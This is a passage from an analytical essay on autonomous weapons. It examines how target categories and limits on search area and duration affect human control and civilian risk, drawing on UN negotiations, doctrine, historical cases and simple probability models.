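Another proposal would give the weapon a second profile, of things to avoid. The weapon would attack a radar unless a hospital was nearby, or a vehicle unless it carried a medical emblem. Article 36 is wary of this for several reasons. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but an avoidance profile would protect only what its designers thought to include. Civilians would have to make themselves recognisable, and many ambulances have no markings or ones that are hard to see. If people knew that an emblem stopped certain weapons from attacking, they might misuse it, which would endanger the hospitals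 and ambulances that rely on it. Commanders might also come to trust the avoidance profile so much that they launched attacks in places they knew little about.

Moyes accepts a simpler avoidance profile for a ship's missile-defence gun, which stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. For other cases, he suggests that users should assess the legality of an attack as if the weapon would not detect and avoid civilians. That seems a sensible compromise, because the avoidance profile could then cancel some strikes, but nobody could cite it as a reason to launch.

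### From radars to vehicles and people

The argument for limits is unusually strong for radars, because they are large, their transmissions reveal them, and few civilian objects emit the same signal. How widely the argument applies therefore depends partly on what else loitering munitions attack. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examined the targets of 24 models from companies in ten countries.

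They chose models from the established producers, mainly Israel and the United States, and from newer ones such as Turkey, Poland and China. They also looked for weapons that had been used in combat, and included a few whose makers had cancelled them or failed to win enough orders. They left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because they lacked reliable data and partly because it may not be a loitering munition. For each model, they first consulted manufacturers and defence ministries, then the press, other catalogues and social media. Mandarin and Russian speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian weapons.

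Watts and Bode classify three of the 24 models in their catalogue as radar hunters, eight as weapons against armour and 13 as weapons against people and light vehicles. In a summary for an ICRC blog, they report that manufacturers advertise 18 of the models for use in populated areas. Most manufacturers say that an operator approves each strike, but at least eight models appear to have software that recognises targets or objects, which Bode and Watts see as a latent ability to attack without approval.

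The blog summary says that 14 models have "anti-personnel target profiles", while the full study says that 14 can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people. These are probably the same 14. A model can carry such a warhead without having a sensor setting that identifies soldiers, and an operator with a camera may still choose every target. The study is therefore better evidence of what armed forces want to hit than of what weapons can recognise by themselves.

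The sample was not random either, so 13 out of 24 is not an estimate of the share of anti-personnel weapons in the world's arsenals. Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers and play it down when addressing international bodies. The data also describe the market at the start of 2023.

The Turkish company STM had advertised its small Kargu-2 quadcopter with an autonomous mode and deep-learning software. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used weapons such as the Kargu-2 against retreating fighters and supply convoys. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. STM replied that an operator carries out every mission. Neither account shows what profile, if any, the weapon used to pick out a fighter.

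If weapons start to select people by sensor, the category will give much less assurance than it does for radars. Soldiers emit no signal that identifies them as combatants. A soldier who has just surrendered may look much the same to the sensor as before, although the law now forbids the attack. Article 36 doubts that any marker could reliably separate fighters from civilians where both are present, and favours a ban on target profiles that represent people. Bode and Watts would also limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature. This would allow weapons like the Harpy, but it would still permit a strike on the radar beside the hospital.

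### The category in the UN talks

States have debated these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over the talks in 2017. A recurring question was whether a person who sets the target category has thereby selected the target. If so, a Harpy would not count as an autonomous weapon, because a human would have made the selection before launch.

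GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, is inconsistent with that reading. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still meet this definition if an operator sets the parameters of the target. The draft also lists limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks among the ways to keep a weapon's effects under control. It was provisional, since nothing was final until states had agreed on everything, but on this point it fits the weak claim. A chair's draft from June 2019, quoted by Article 36, was more explicit, stating that such constraints could help but in general "would not alone be sufficient" to ensure that an attack was lawful.

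By September 2026 the draft definition also mentioned a "specific group of targets", and some delegations asked what the phrase meant. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair explained that it refers to a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The phrase does not cover a category within which the weapon works out which objects to attack, so a weapon that chooses in this way stays within the definition.

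The distinction between choosing a category of target and choosing a particular target is close to the one in the Pentagon's directive. The pilot who has seen the tank column has chosen a particular target, while the Harpy crew with its signal library has chosen a category. A crew that sends a Harpy to wait above three known radars is harder to classify. It has identified a group, but the weapon could also attack a fourth radar of the same type if one drove into the area and switched on.

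The chair also said that the definition depends on what a weapon is capable of, regardless of what its designers built it for. The Harpy would then probably meet the definition even on the three-radar mission. But the sensor fuzed weapon might also meet it, even when the pilot has seen the column, because the weapon can search for targets that no one has seen. It is not obvious how the chair's two explanations fit together.

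The chair then suspended the meeting until the evening, when the group was due to finalise and adopt its report. Before that, Turkey, which uses the Harpy, stated its interpretation for the record. It accepted the definition only as a description. It said the text did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, and that references to human control and judgment did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. A state could therefore agree that the Harpy is an autonomous weapon and still maintain that its crew had exercised enough control by the time of launch.

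## Limits on the area a weapon may search

A crew keeps a Harpy away from a hospital by setting a search area that excludes the hospital. Much of the argument that people stay in control therefore depends on the area limit.

Some autonomous weapons hardly need a limit on the area they search. A missile-defence gun in a fixed position can hit only what comes within its range. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, point out that the gun's operator knows roughly where any shot will land and is on the spot to notice changes. The user of a weapon that flies off to search has neither advantage, so Kayser and Pletsch want rules that limit such a weapon's area and duration. They also note that some weapons require the user to enter new limits for every mission, which forces the user to think about the place, while others offer a few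 pre-programmed modes.

### How a crew sets the boundary

The British missile Brimstone is an example of a weapon with a limited search area. Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, a briefing by an RAF squadron's weapons leader, lists its settings: a target position in latitude, longitude and altitude, the distances at which to start searching, stop searching and self-destruct, and an attack mode. After release, the missile flies towards the target position. At the start-search distance, its radar begins sweeping a strip of ground for armoured vehicles. If it finds a match, the missile tracks and attacks it. If it reaches the stop-search distance without a match, it stops searching and flies on to the self-destruct distance, where it destroys itself.

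The near and far edges of the search area are two distances along the flight path, and its width depends on how wide a strip the radar covers. Mulholland describes three attack modes. In a point attack, every missile searches the same area. In a column attack, three or six missiles fly at a line of vehicles and each attacks a different vehicle, counting along the line. In an area attack, the crew enters one target position and the aircraft releases between 3 and 12 missiles, each of which calculates its own search area from that position, its weapon number and the order of release.

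The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* traces the missile to the Cold War, when its designers meant it to attack armoured formations. A later upgrade added laser guidance, which lets a person mark a particular object, but the missile kept its search mode. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) still lists fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. According to the RAF's description, quoted by Think Defence, crews use the "indirect" mode when they cannot see the targets or their position. British Typhoon jets carry the missile, and in October 2026 the Ministry of Defence said clearances were in place for its use on the Protector drone.

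The RAF fired 22 Brimstones in its 2005 evaluation and 21 hit. This result measures how reliably the missile strikes a test target, not how often it would select the wrong vehicle on a road with civilian traffic.

Limiting where a weapon may search is also weaker than limiting where it may do harm. If a Brimstone detects a moving vehicle just short of the stop-search distance, the strike could presumably land a little beyond it. Blast and fragments can also cross that boundary. The American manual *JP 3-09* defines a stricter measure for places that need protection, the "no-fire area", into which commanders prohibit both fires and their effects. To give a hospital that much protection, a crew has to end the search area well short of the building.

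### Dependence on navigation

A weapon stays inside a boundary by comparing its estimated position with stored coordinates. An enemy can jam satellite navigation or feed it false signals, and inertial sensors, which work out position from the weapon's own movements, become less accurate over time. If the estimate is wrong, the weapon can search the next village while its calculated position is still inside the boundary. A rule that makes it turn back or self-destruct at the edge does not help, because the rule relies on the same estimate.

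The coordinates people enter can also be wrong. According to *JP 3-09*, handheld and vehicle-mounted target-locating devices have errors ranging from 10 metres at a distance of 1 km to more than 300 metres at maximum range.

A crew can allow for such errors by leaving a margin, but the margin takes up a larger share of a smaller area. Suppose the total error could be as much as 300 metres. To be sure that the weapon stays inside a box of 5 km by 4 km, the crew has to programme a smaller box with its edges 300 metres further in, which leaves about 15 of the 20 km². In a box of 2.5 km by 2 km, the same margin takes up almost half the area.

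Jamming makes this problem worse in a second way. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes it as a reason to build drones that can navigate, search and strike without an operator. But where jamming cuts the operator's link, satellite navigation may well be unreliable too. *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН on drones and missiles that work without GPS or a constant link, describes using AI to navigate and correct routes under jamming. How well an area limit holds then depends on how accurately that software locates the weapon.

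### Kill boxes

CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes Brimstone's search area as a designated "kill box", but a kill box in American doctrine serves a different purpose.

*JP 3-09* defines a kill box as a three-dimensional area used to coordinate attacks by different parts of a force. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), an article for the US forces' centre for joint tactics, describes how kill boxes developed. In the 1991 Gulf War, they were map areas about 30 nautical miles long and slightly less wide, so each covered up to about 3,100 km². Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners divided each one into nine squares of 10 by 10 nautical miles. Under rules published in 2005, a box could also follow terrain or grid coordinates, or be a circle around a point. A "blue" box lets aircraft attack ground targets inside it without further coordination with the headquarters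 that set it up. A "purple" box also lets artillery and other surface weapons fire into it.

Kill boxes keep friendly forces out of each other's way. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) says that the whole purpose of a kill box is to show that the necessary coordination has already happened, so that crews can attack quickly. A kill box does not establish what the objects inside it are. Defense One's *When the Enemy Is Everywhere* (2016) quotes an Air Force major, Greg Defore, who explained in 2003 that crews still had to identify each target by sight. They might be certain that a vehicle was not friendly and still hold fire, because it could be a farm vehicle or a truck carrying food aid.

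The kill box therefore worked alongside a pilot's judgment of each target. If a commander sends a fire-and-forget weapon into the same box, nobody looks for the food truck. The boundary and the target profile then have to replace the judgment that the doctrine assigned to the pilot. Citing kill boxes as proof that armed forces already accept control by area leaves out the pilot's role.

Even coordinating kill boxes takes constant effort. Fillman and DeFore write that in large operations, commanders may have updated their airspace orders up to 12 times a day in the opening phase. A 2021 test confirmed that staff at every level still had to track the status of kill boxes by hand, partly because the software for issuing airspace orders still used a 2004 message format that had no code for a kill box. Unlike a pilot with a radio, a weapon without a communications link cannot receive notice that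 a box has closed.

### Zone-searching weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere

Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine do not search a zone by themselves. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that they typically do not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target on their own. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that drones with machine learning generally still need an operator, for example to identify a target.

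Headlines can blur the difference between finding a target and homing on one. In September 2026 Шподарева (2026), in *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* ("AI drones find and destroy targets by themselves"), reported on trials run by Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, its defence-technology cluster. Six of the seven manufacturers passed and were recommended for purchase. The ministry tested automatic homing on moving ground targets, which can take over after a pilot has found the target. This keeps a drone on course if jamming cuts the link in the last seconds, and it does not require the drone to choose a target.

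The clearest account of drones that searched a zone comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center and described a test to *New Scientist* for a report published on 10 June 2026. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a "Terminator mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* dates the trial to 2024 and quotes Kokhanovskyy saying that everything found "in this particular area will be dead". The drones had no video feed or link to an operator, and he said his company had not repeated the trial.

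This evidence comes from one drone maker, who spoke about two years after the event. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat. The UN panel's report on the Kargu-2 in Libya describes a possible earlier case, but is just as hard to verify.

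If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the area was almost the only limit on what the drones could attack. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) says the drones were instructed to destroy anything in a given area, which hardly restricts the type of target. The crew had to rely on their belief that only Russian soldiers were inside that area. That belief may have been reasonable on an open stretch of the front, but it would not have been a few kilometres away in Chasiv Yar, where several hundred civilians were still living in the spring of 2024.

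Two other reports from 2026 concern weapons that chose their own targets. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that relied on a human-drawn map, so a person had at least marked out the ground beforehand. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports on an attack that Euromaidan Press filed under strikes on civilians. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. Investigators can learn the target profile from such software, but not where the crew had allowed the drone to search or whether they had set any boundary.

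### What a smaller area buys

Suppose a weapon can attack only once, and call an object "wrong" if the weapon's crew would have refused to attack it. A bus is a wrong object for an anti-tank weapon, and a real radar beside a full hospital is a wrong object for an anti-radar weapon. Let *f* be the rate, per square kilometre searched, at which the weapon would attack wrong objects, and *t* the rate at which it would attack right ones. Both rates depend on how many such objects there are and how readily the weapon attacks them.

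In a tiny patch of ground, the chance of an attack is *f* + *t* multiplied by the size of the patch. The weapon reaches the next patch only if it has not yet attacked. If the objects are scattered at random, the chance that it attacks something while searching an area *A* is

P(any attack) = 1 − exp(−(*f* + *t*)*A*)

When an attack happens, the chance that the weapon has attacked the wrong object is *f*/(*f* + *t*). This chance does not depend on the size of the search area, so a smaller area makes an attack less likely but does not make a given attack more likely to be right.

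The figures below are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon. In both places, *t* is 0.045 per km². The value of *f* is 0.002 in the quiet place and 0.02 in the busy place.

| Place and area | Wrong object attacked | Right object attacked | No attack | Wrong share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, 20 km² | 2.6% | 58% | 39% | 4.3% |
| Quiet, 5 km² | 0.9% | 20% | 79% | 4.3% |
| Busy, 20 km² | 22% | 50% | 27% | 31% |
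| Busy, 5 km² | 8.5% | 19% | 72% | 31% |

In the quiet place, cutting the area by three-quarters reduces the chance of a wrong attack from 2.6 to 0.9 percent, which benefits anyone living there. But it also reduces the crew's chance of hitting a right object by about two-thirds. If the crew then launches more weapons until one attacks something, the chance that this attack is wrong is still 4.3 percent.

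The choice of place matters much more than the size of the area. A weapon confined to 5 km² of the busy place is over three times as likely to attack a wrong object as one that searches all 20 km² of the quiet place. To reduce the risk in the busy place to 2.6 percent, the crew would have to shrink the area to about 1.4 km². The weapon would then have only a 6 percent chance of hitting an intended target.

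Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology published the same mathematics more than twenty years ago to study how well small search munitions would work. One project to build such munitions, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, aimed for each to cover 50 km², according to a programme summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) used the same area in his example and derived the formula above for a munition that is lost when it attacks.

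Jacques called *f* the "false target attack rate" and reported that earlier analyses had found it to be the most critical factor in whether such munitions succeed. He varied it from 0.001 to 0.1 per km². In his example with several targets, the munition attacks real targets at a rate of 0.08 per km², so the share of attacks made on false targets runs from about 1 percent to 56 percent. He stressed that the false target attack rate depends on the surroundings as well as on the sensor. It would be much lower for a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van around a highway intersection.

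His rate counts only cases of mistaken identity. His model would count an attack on a real radar beside a hospital as a success, so rates measured this way understate the *f* that matters for contextual judgment.

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, examined making the sensor stricter as another way to reduce wrong attacks. In one example, the munition searches 5 square units of ground where false targets outnumber real ones by ten to one. At the setting that hits the most real targets, it attacks a real one 79 percent of the time and a false one 16 percent of the time. If a planner will accept at most a 10 percent chance of a false attack, a stricter setting meets that limit, and the munition still hits a real target 71 percent of the time. Putting the same numbers into their formula shows that a planner who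 shrinks the area instead must cut it to about 1.5 square units, which lowers the chance of hitting a real target to 49 percent.

Kish and colleagues also treat a case in which a smaller search area improves the odds that an attack is correct. Intelligence gives a probable position for the target, and the munition spirals outwards from that point. The target is most likely to be near the centre, while false targets are spread evenly, so searching farther out adds mostly false attacks. Their example uses a search radius of ten times the standard error of the position. By their formulas, cutting the radius to twice the standard error lowers the chance of a false attack from 39 to 25 percent, and the chance of a correct one only from 61 to 57 percent.

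This is good evidence that area limits help in some cases. A tight boundary around a known or suspected site improves the odds of hitting the right target because someone knows something about that site, whereas in unknown country it just makes the weapon less likely to attack. An outsider therefore can't judge much about a crew's control from a limit of "no more than 20 km²" unless the crew can also say what is in that area and how recently anyone looked.

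The model is crude because civilians and vehicles cluster along roads and in towns instead of scattering at random. This clustering is another reason the boundary's location matters. Excluding a quarter of the area lowers the wrong share if that quarter contains most of the wrong objects, but can raise it if the quarter is empty.

The model also shows why an area limit needs a limit on the number of weapons. Suppose a crew divides the quiet 20 km² equally among four weapons. A single weapon would stop after its first attack, but four weapons can make four. The expected number of wrong attacks rises from 0.026 to 0.036, although the total area and the wrong share are the same. Brimstone's area attack spreads missiles in a similar way. If several weapons search the same ground, their mistakes may also be correlated. In an example by Jacques, a munition has a 10 percent chance of attacking a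 non-target, but a 14.5 percent chance if an earlier munition has mistaken that object for a target.

### Zones that replaced judgment about the people inside

In the model, a crew lowers *f* by finding a place with fewer wrong objects. Armed forces have sometimes done something superficially similar by declaring everyone inside a boundary an enemy.

The American "free-fire zones" in Vietnam are the best-known case. US and South Vietnamese forces marked out areas they regarded as enemy territory and told civilians to leave, or forced them out. Troops and aircrews could then attack inside the zone with far fewer restrictions, on the assumption that whoever remained was Viet Cong. The term survives in *JP 3-09* as "free-fire area", an area into which any weapon may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that established it. Like the definition of a kill box, this one does not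 address who is inside. In Vietnam, permission to fire without coordination was often treated as if it also meant that everyone inside was an enemy.

The assumption failed because some people refused to leave their fields and family graves, and others found the camps unbearable and came back. In January 1967, during Operation Cedar Falls, American troops removed about 6,000 people from the village of Ben Suc and its neighbours, and destroyed the houses. Bernard Rogers, a general who took part and later wrote the US Army's history of the operation, flew over the area two days after it ended. He saw many people on foot and on bicycles who appeared to him to be Viet Cong. He may have been right about most of them, but a returning farmer would have looked much the same from a helicopter.

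Treating everyone in the zone as an enemy does not change *f*. It only changes how deaths are recorded, so a strike that kills a farmer counts as a success. Using an autonomous weapon that attacks anything inside a boundary, as Kokhanovskyy described, relies on the same assumption, with no pilot who might notice that it is false.

*When the Enemy Is Everywhere* argues that American kill boxes changed in the same way once the US began to use them with drones against irregular fighters. It claims that people were sometimes counted as guilty afterwards simply because they had been inside a box. The article is an essay and does not document a particular strike, so it is weaker evidence than the record from Vietnam. Its explanation, which is plausible, is that kill boxes worked against Iraq's army because crews could recognise enemy vehicles, but fighters without uniforms or tanks were much harder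 to recognise.

Navies have used such zones for longer. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone, announced that it would destroy enemy merchant ships there, and warned neutral ships that they would be in danger. Three months later a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* there, killing nearly 1,200 people. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal held that Germany had broken the law during the war by declaring zones and sinking neutral merchant ships that entered them. It did not base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare, partly because Britain and the United States had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare.

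Under the *San Remo Manual* (1994), a restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of lawyers and naval experts, declaring a zone does not release a state from any of its duties under humanitarian law, and the same law applies inside the zone as outside. The zone may be no larger and last no longer than military necessity and proportionality strictly require. The state must announce the zone's position, extent and duration, and provide safe passage for neutral ships where necessary. The manual is not a treaty, but it carries considerable authority among states and naval lawyers.

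The Falklands War shows that a ship's position inside or outside a declared zone does not determine whether it is a lawful target. In April 1982 Britain announced a total exclusion zone of 200 nautical miles around the islands and said it would treat any ship or aircraft inside without permission as hostile. On 2 May a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone, killing 323 people. The sinking caused a long political row, but an enemy warship is a military objective whether or not it is inside such a zone. By the same reasoning, a fishing boat does not become a target merely by straying into one.

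An area limit on an autonomous weapon can be good evidence that the crew took precautions, but it does not make the objects inside the area military objectives.

### The defence of warned and emptied zones

There is still a serious case for zones. If a force announces where it will attack, gives people time and a safe route to leave, and keeps others out, fewer civilians will be in the area when the weapons arrive. Additional Protocol I requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.

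In the model, a warning that works reduces *f* itself. If nine out of ten wrong objects left the busy place, its rate would fall from 0.02 to 0.002 and its wrong share from 31 percent to 4.3 percent. Shrinking the search area by any amount could not produce these reductions. The sea around the Falklands was well suited to a warning because the zone was remote, little civilian traffic had reason to cross it, and crews could stay away without giving up their homes.

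On land, the people who remain after a warning are often those least able to leave, such as the old, the sick, and hospital patients with the staff who look after them. They still count in the proportionality assessment. A warning protects people only if they leave, so somebody has to check whether they have. The mistake in free-fire zones was to rely on the announcement instead of checking.

A public warning also has a military disadvantage, because the enemy learns where to expect an attack. The crew of a mobile radar can drive out with the civilians, and then *t* falls along with *f*. A commander hunting radars whose positions are unknown therefore has a reason not to give a warning.

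## Limits on how long a weapon may operate

A check that people have left an area can be out of date by the time the weapon strikes, because they may have come back. The strong claim relies on the time limit to deal with this. If the weapon must strike soon or not at all, conditions should still be close to those the crew knew about.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper for the UN talks, distinguishes knowing the process by which a weapon works (narrow predictability) from knowing what will result (broad predictability). The ICRC accepts that limiting how long the weapon operates can make the results more predictable, but only "to some extent".

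### From seconds to years

The longest possible gap between the last human decision and the strike varies enormously between weapons:

| Weapon | Longest gap | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking charge from a sensor fuzed weapon | Seconds | It reaches the ground or destroys itself |
| HARM anti-radar missile | About 4.5 minutes | Fuel |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk, on a 1976 test flight | About 40 minutes | Fuel |
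| American scatterable mine, shortest setting | 4 hours | Timer |
| Harpy NG | About 9 hours | Fuel or programmed self-destruction |
| American scatterable mine, longest setting | 15 days | Timer, with a battery that runs down as a back-up |
| Mine with no self-destruct mechanism | Years | Someone clears it or sets it off |

The Tomahawk figure is an estimate based on the distance flown at about 500 knots. Scatterable mines are spread over the ground by aircraft or artillery. On their shortest setting, they stay active for less than half as long as a Harpy NG can fly, so mines are not always among the weapons that operate longest.

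The crew's knowledge of the target area is only as recent as the last time anyone looked at it, which may have been before launch. If a crew relies on a satellite image that is three hours old, even a missile with a ten-minute flight strikes on information more than three hours old. The Harpy's flight to its patrol area adds to the delay. In the example mission at the start, the search began about 1 hour 40 minutes after launch, so the crew's information was at least that old by then.

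### How an observation ages

A simple model shows how quickly an observation loses its value. Suppose a crew sees at launch that a site is empty. Visitors then arrive at random at an average rate *r* and stay for an average time *d*. Lengths of stay follow an exponential distribution, so a visitor who has been there for an hour is as likely to leave in the next minute as one who has just arrived.

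Someone who arrived a time *u* before the strike is still there with probability exp(−*u*/*d*). Adding this up over every possible arrival time between launch and a strike at time *t* gives the expected number of visitors at the site:

*rd*(1 − exp(−*t*/*d*))

If visitors arrive independently, the number present follows a Poisson distribution, for which the chance of zero is exp(−expected number). The chance that someone is there is therefore

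P(someone there) = 1 − exp(−*rd*(1 − exp(−*t*/*d*)))

All numbers in this model are illustrative. If people visit a site once every two hours on average and stay for an average of 15 minutes, the chance that someone is there is 0.8 percent 1 minute after the crew sees it empty, 5.9 percent after 10 minutes and 11.7 percent after 2 hours. It then hardly rises, because visitors leave about as often as they arrive. Somebody who knew only these averages would also put the chance at just under 12 percent, so after two hours the crew's observation adds almost no information.

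The table compares this site, which could be a village well, with a road and a remote hut. On the road, a car comes by every minute on average and spends 10 seconds within reach of the blast. At the hut, somebody arrives every eight days on average and stays for a day. The last column gives the longest delay that keeps the chance of striking during someone's visit to 2 percent.

| Site, seen empty at the start | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 9 hours | Delay for a 2% chance |
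|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 15.3% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.4% | About 1 second |
| Well | 0.8% | 5.9% | 11.7% | 11.8% | About 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Hut | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.8% | About 4 hours |

Although the well and the hut are occupied equally often in the long run, people come and go so slowly at the hut that an observation of it is still useful after two hours. A time limit ensures that what the crew knew at launch stays useful only if the limit is short compared with the time the scene takes to change, so no single number of minutes suits every place.

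The limit would come too late for a Harpy hunting a radar near the well, because the chance that someone is at the well has already reached 11.7 percent when the weapon arrives after 1 hour 40 minutes. Cutting the search from about seven hours to 20 minutes would make a strike less likely, as a smaller search area does, but any strike that did happen would be no safer for people at the well.

Some changes last, such as a displaced family moving into an empty building. *d* is then very long and the formula becomes 1 − exp(−*rt*), so the risk keeps growing. If one family a month moves in on average, the chance that somebody lives there is 1.2 percent after nine hours and 39 percent after 15 days. A shorter time limit does reduce this risk, even when the limit is measured in hours or days.

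A defender of the strong claim has a good reply, which is that the same arithmetic applies to a cruise missile's two-hour flight. But a cruise missile's planner needs to know how often people visit a single site, while a Harpy crew needs to know this for every possible radar site.

The other reply is that a crew can rely on people's habits instead of a recent look. If nobody goes to the well at night, the crew can launch at midnight and set the limit to expire before dawn. Four hours at night may well be safer than ten minutes at midday. This is probably the best use of a time limit where people come and go, but it depends on which hours the limit covers, and somebody has to know the village well enough to choose them. War also changes habits, and people who fetch water by day in peacetime may go at night if there is daytime shelling.

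The model keeps *r* constant, so it leaves out such changes. It also assumes that people arrive independently, but a bus can bring thirty at once, and in real attacks people have come because of the fighting. Finally, it assumes that the site was empty, although a camera may miss people indoors.

### When the target moves

A ship travelling at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position after 30 minutes. That is a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. The area grows with the square of the time, so after an hour it is four times as large. Knowing the ship's course narrows the search, but the captain may change course.

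The American Harpoon anti-ship missile avoided most of this problem because its flight was short. According to Holland's *Outlaw Shark The Beginning of Third Party Targeting at Sea*, its designers relied on the missile arriving before the target had gone far. Early Harpoons had a range of about 60 miles. At 500 knots they would cover that distance in about seven minutes, and in that time a 30-knot ship could reach any point in an area of about 40 square nautical miles. The missile flew to a point near the reported position, switched on its seeker and attacked without further orders.

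The US Navy also wanted a missile to match the 250-mile range of Soviet anti-ship missiles. It began developing the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in 1972 with a planned range of 140 miles, and Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the project, later had this extended to over 300 nautical miles. The longer flight gave a target more time to move, so engineers had to add a search at the end. Locke modeled the search on the scout bombers at the Battle of Midway, and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University worked out the search patterns in 1975.

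In a test in December 1976, the missile flew 175 nautical miles towards its target and then began to search. It flew another 173 before it found the target, which was 240 miles from the launch point. The missile had no communication link during the flight. Even if a crew had chosen a particular ship, after such a long flight the missile had to search a wide area for a ship and attack what it found. This delay made it more like a Harpy than an ordinary missile aimed at a chosen object.

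Old information made the circle even bigger. American satellites located ships by their radio and radar signals and sent the data to ground stations. Analysts ashore combined it with other intelligence and passed it on to the fleet. In the Outlaw Shark experiment, which tested this chain, a submarine received data as little as six minutes after the detection. Even a six-minute delay, added to a 30-minute flight, enlarges the circle from about 700 to about 1,000 square nautical miles.

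### Why the Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk

In 1981 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said the Navy should resolve some basic issues before the missile went into production. The Navy put the missile on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. CSIS reports that the Navy removed all of these missiles from its warships in 1994 and later converted them to another version.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the missile was in service only briefly because the fleet could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and because a fast ship could move a significant distance while the subsonic missile was on its way. Critics also argued that its seeker was badly suited to waters where enemy ships mixed with non-combatants.

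Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*, calls the case for withdrawal "ill-conceived". He points out that the Navy could still have aimed the Tomahawk at targets beyond the Harpoon's range, even if it could not use the Tomahawk's full range. He also says NATO might have had to fight the Soviet navy in the crowded waters of the Mediterranean and the Baltic anyway. The first point is a good argument that the missile was militarily useful. The second is a reason to have some anti-ship missile in those seas, but it doesn't reduce the risk to the ferries and tankers there.

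The withdrawal also had causes unrelated to autonomous search. The Soviet surface fleet, the missile's main target, was disappearing, so the Navy had less need for the anti-ship version. The land-attack Tomahawk had become famous in the 1991 Gulf War, so the Navy had an obvious use for the converted missiles.

Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on a naval history blog, describes a 1980s simulation in which 139 missiles searched for their targets. Only 17 of them, or 12 percent, hit the ship they were fired at, while the Navy's goal was 90 percent. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 presumably hit nothing.

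If the target is the category "enemy ships", the result looks much better, since 70 of the 78 hits were on enemy ships. A defender of the strong claim could reasonably count all 70 as what the crew intended. But about one hit in ten was on a neutral ship, although a second-hand account of one simulation is weak evidence for that rate. Confusion over ships' identities was a well-known problem. *Air-launched missile attacks on ships* (Nyland, 1979), a RAND analysis, found that it limited such attacks more than defences against sea-skimming missiles did.

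CIMSEC (2024), a naval affairs publisher, makes the best case for letting missiles deal with uncertainty about a warship's location themselves. It argues that planners should compare the area where the warship might be with the area that a whole salvo's seekers can sweep together. A row of missiles can cover a lot of sea, so an area of several hundred square miles may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. A wider sweep helps find the warship, but it also takes in more of the other ships nearby, and the missiles still have to distinguish the warship from them.

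The other solution is to send the missile newer information. Later land-attack Tomahawks have a two-way satellite link that lets operators retarget them in flight. Filipoff notes that slow, long-range missiles depend especially heavily on such updates. The US Navy has since returned to long-range attacks on moving ships with the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, a new version that Army Recognition's *US Navy's USS Spruance destroyer fires new Maritime Strike Tomahawk missile* describes as restoring an ability lost in the 1990s.

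In the ageing model, a fresh look at the target resets *t* to zero, whereas a time limit fixed at launch only caps *t*. If operators can see the target area and update the missile, a 40-minute flight may be acceptable where a 10-minute flight without updates would not be. An update that gives only the ship's new position is less useful, because it does not show whether a ferry has come alongside.

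### Legal time limits on mines

States have set legal time limits on weapons for more than a century. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 concerns naval mines that explode on contact. Article 1 forbids laying unanchored mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so when they miss.

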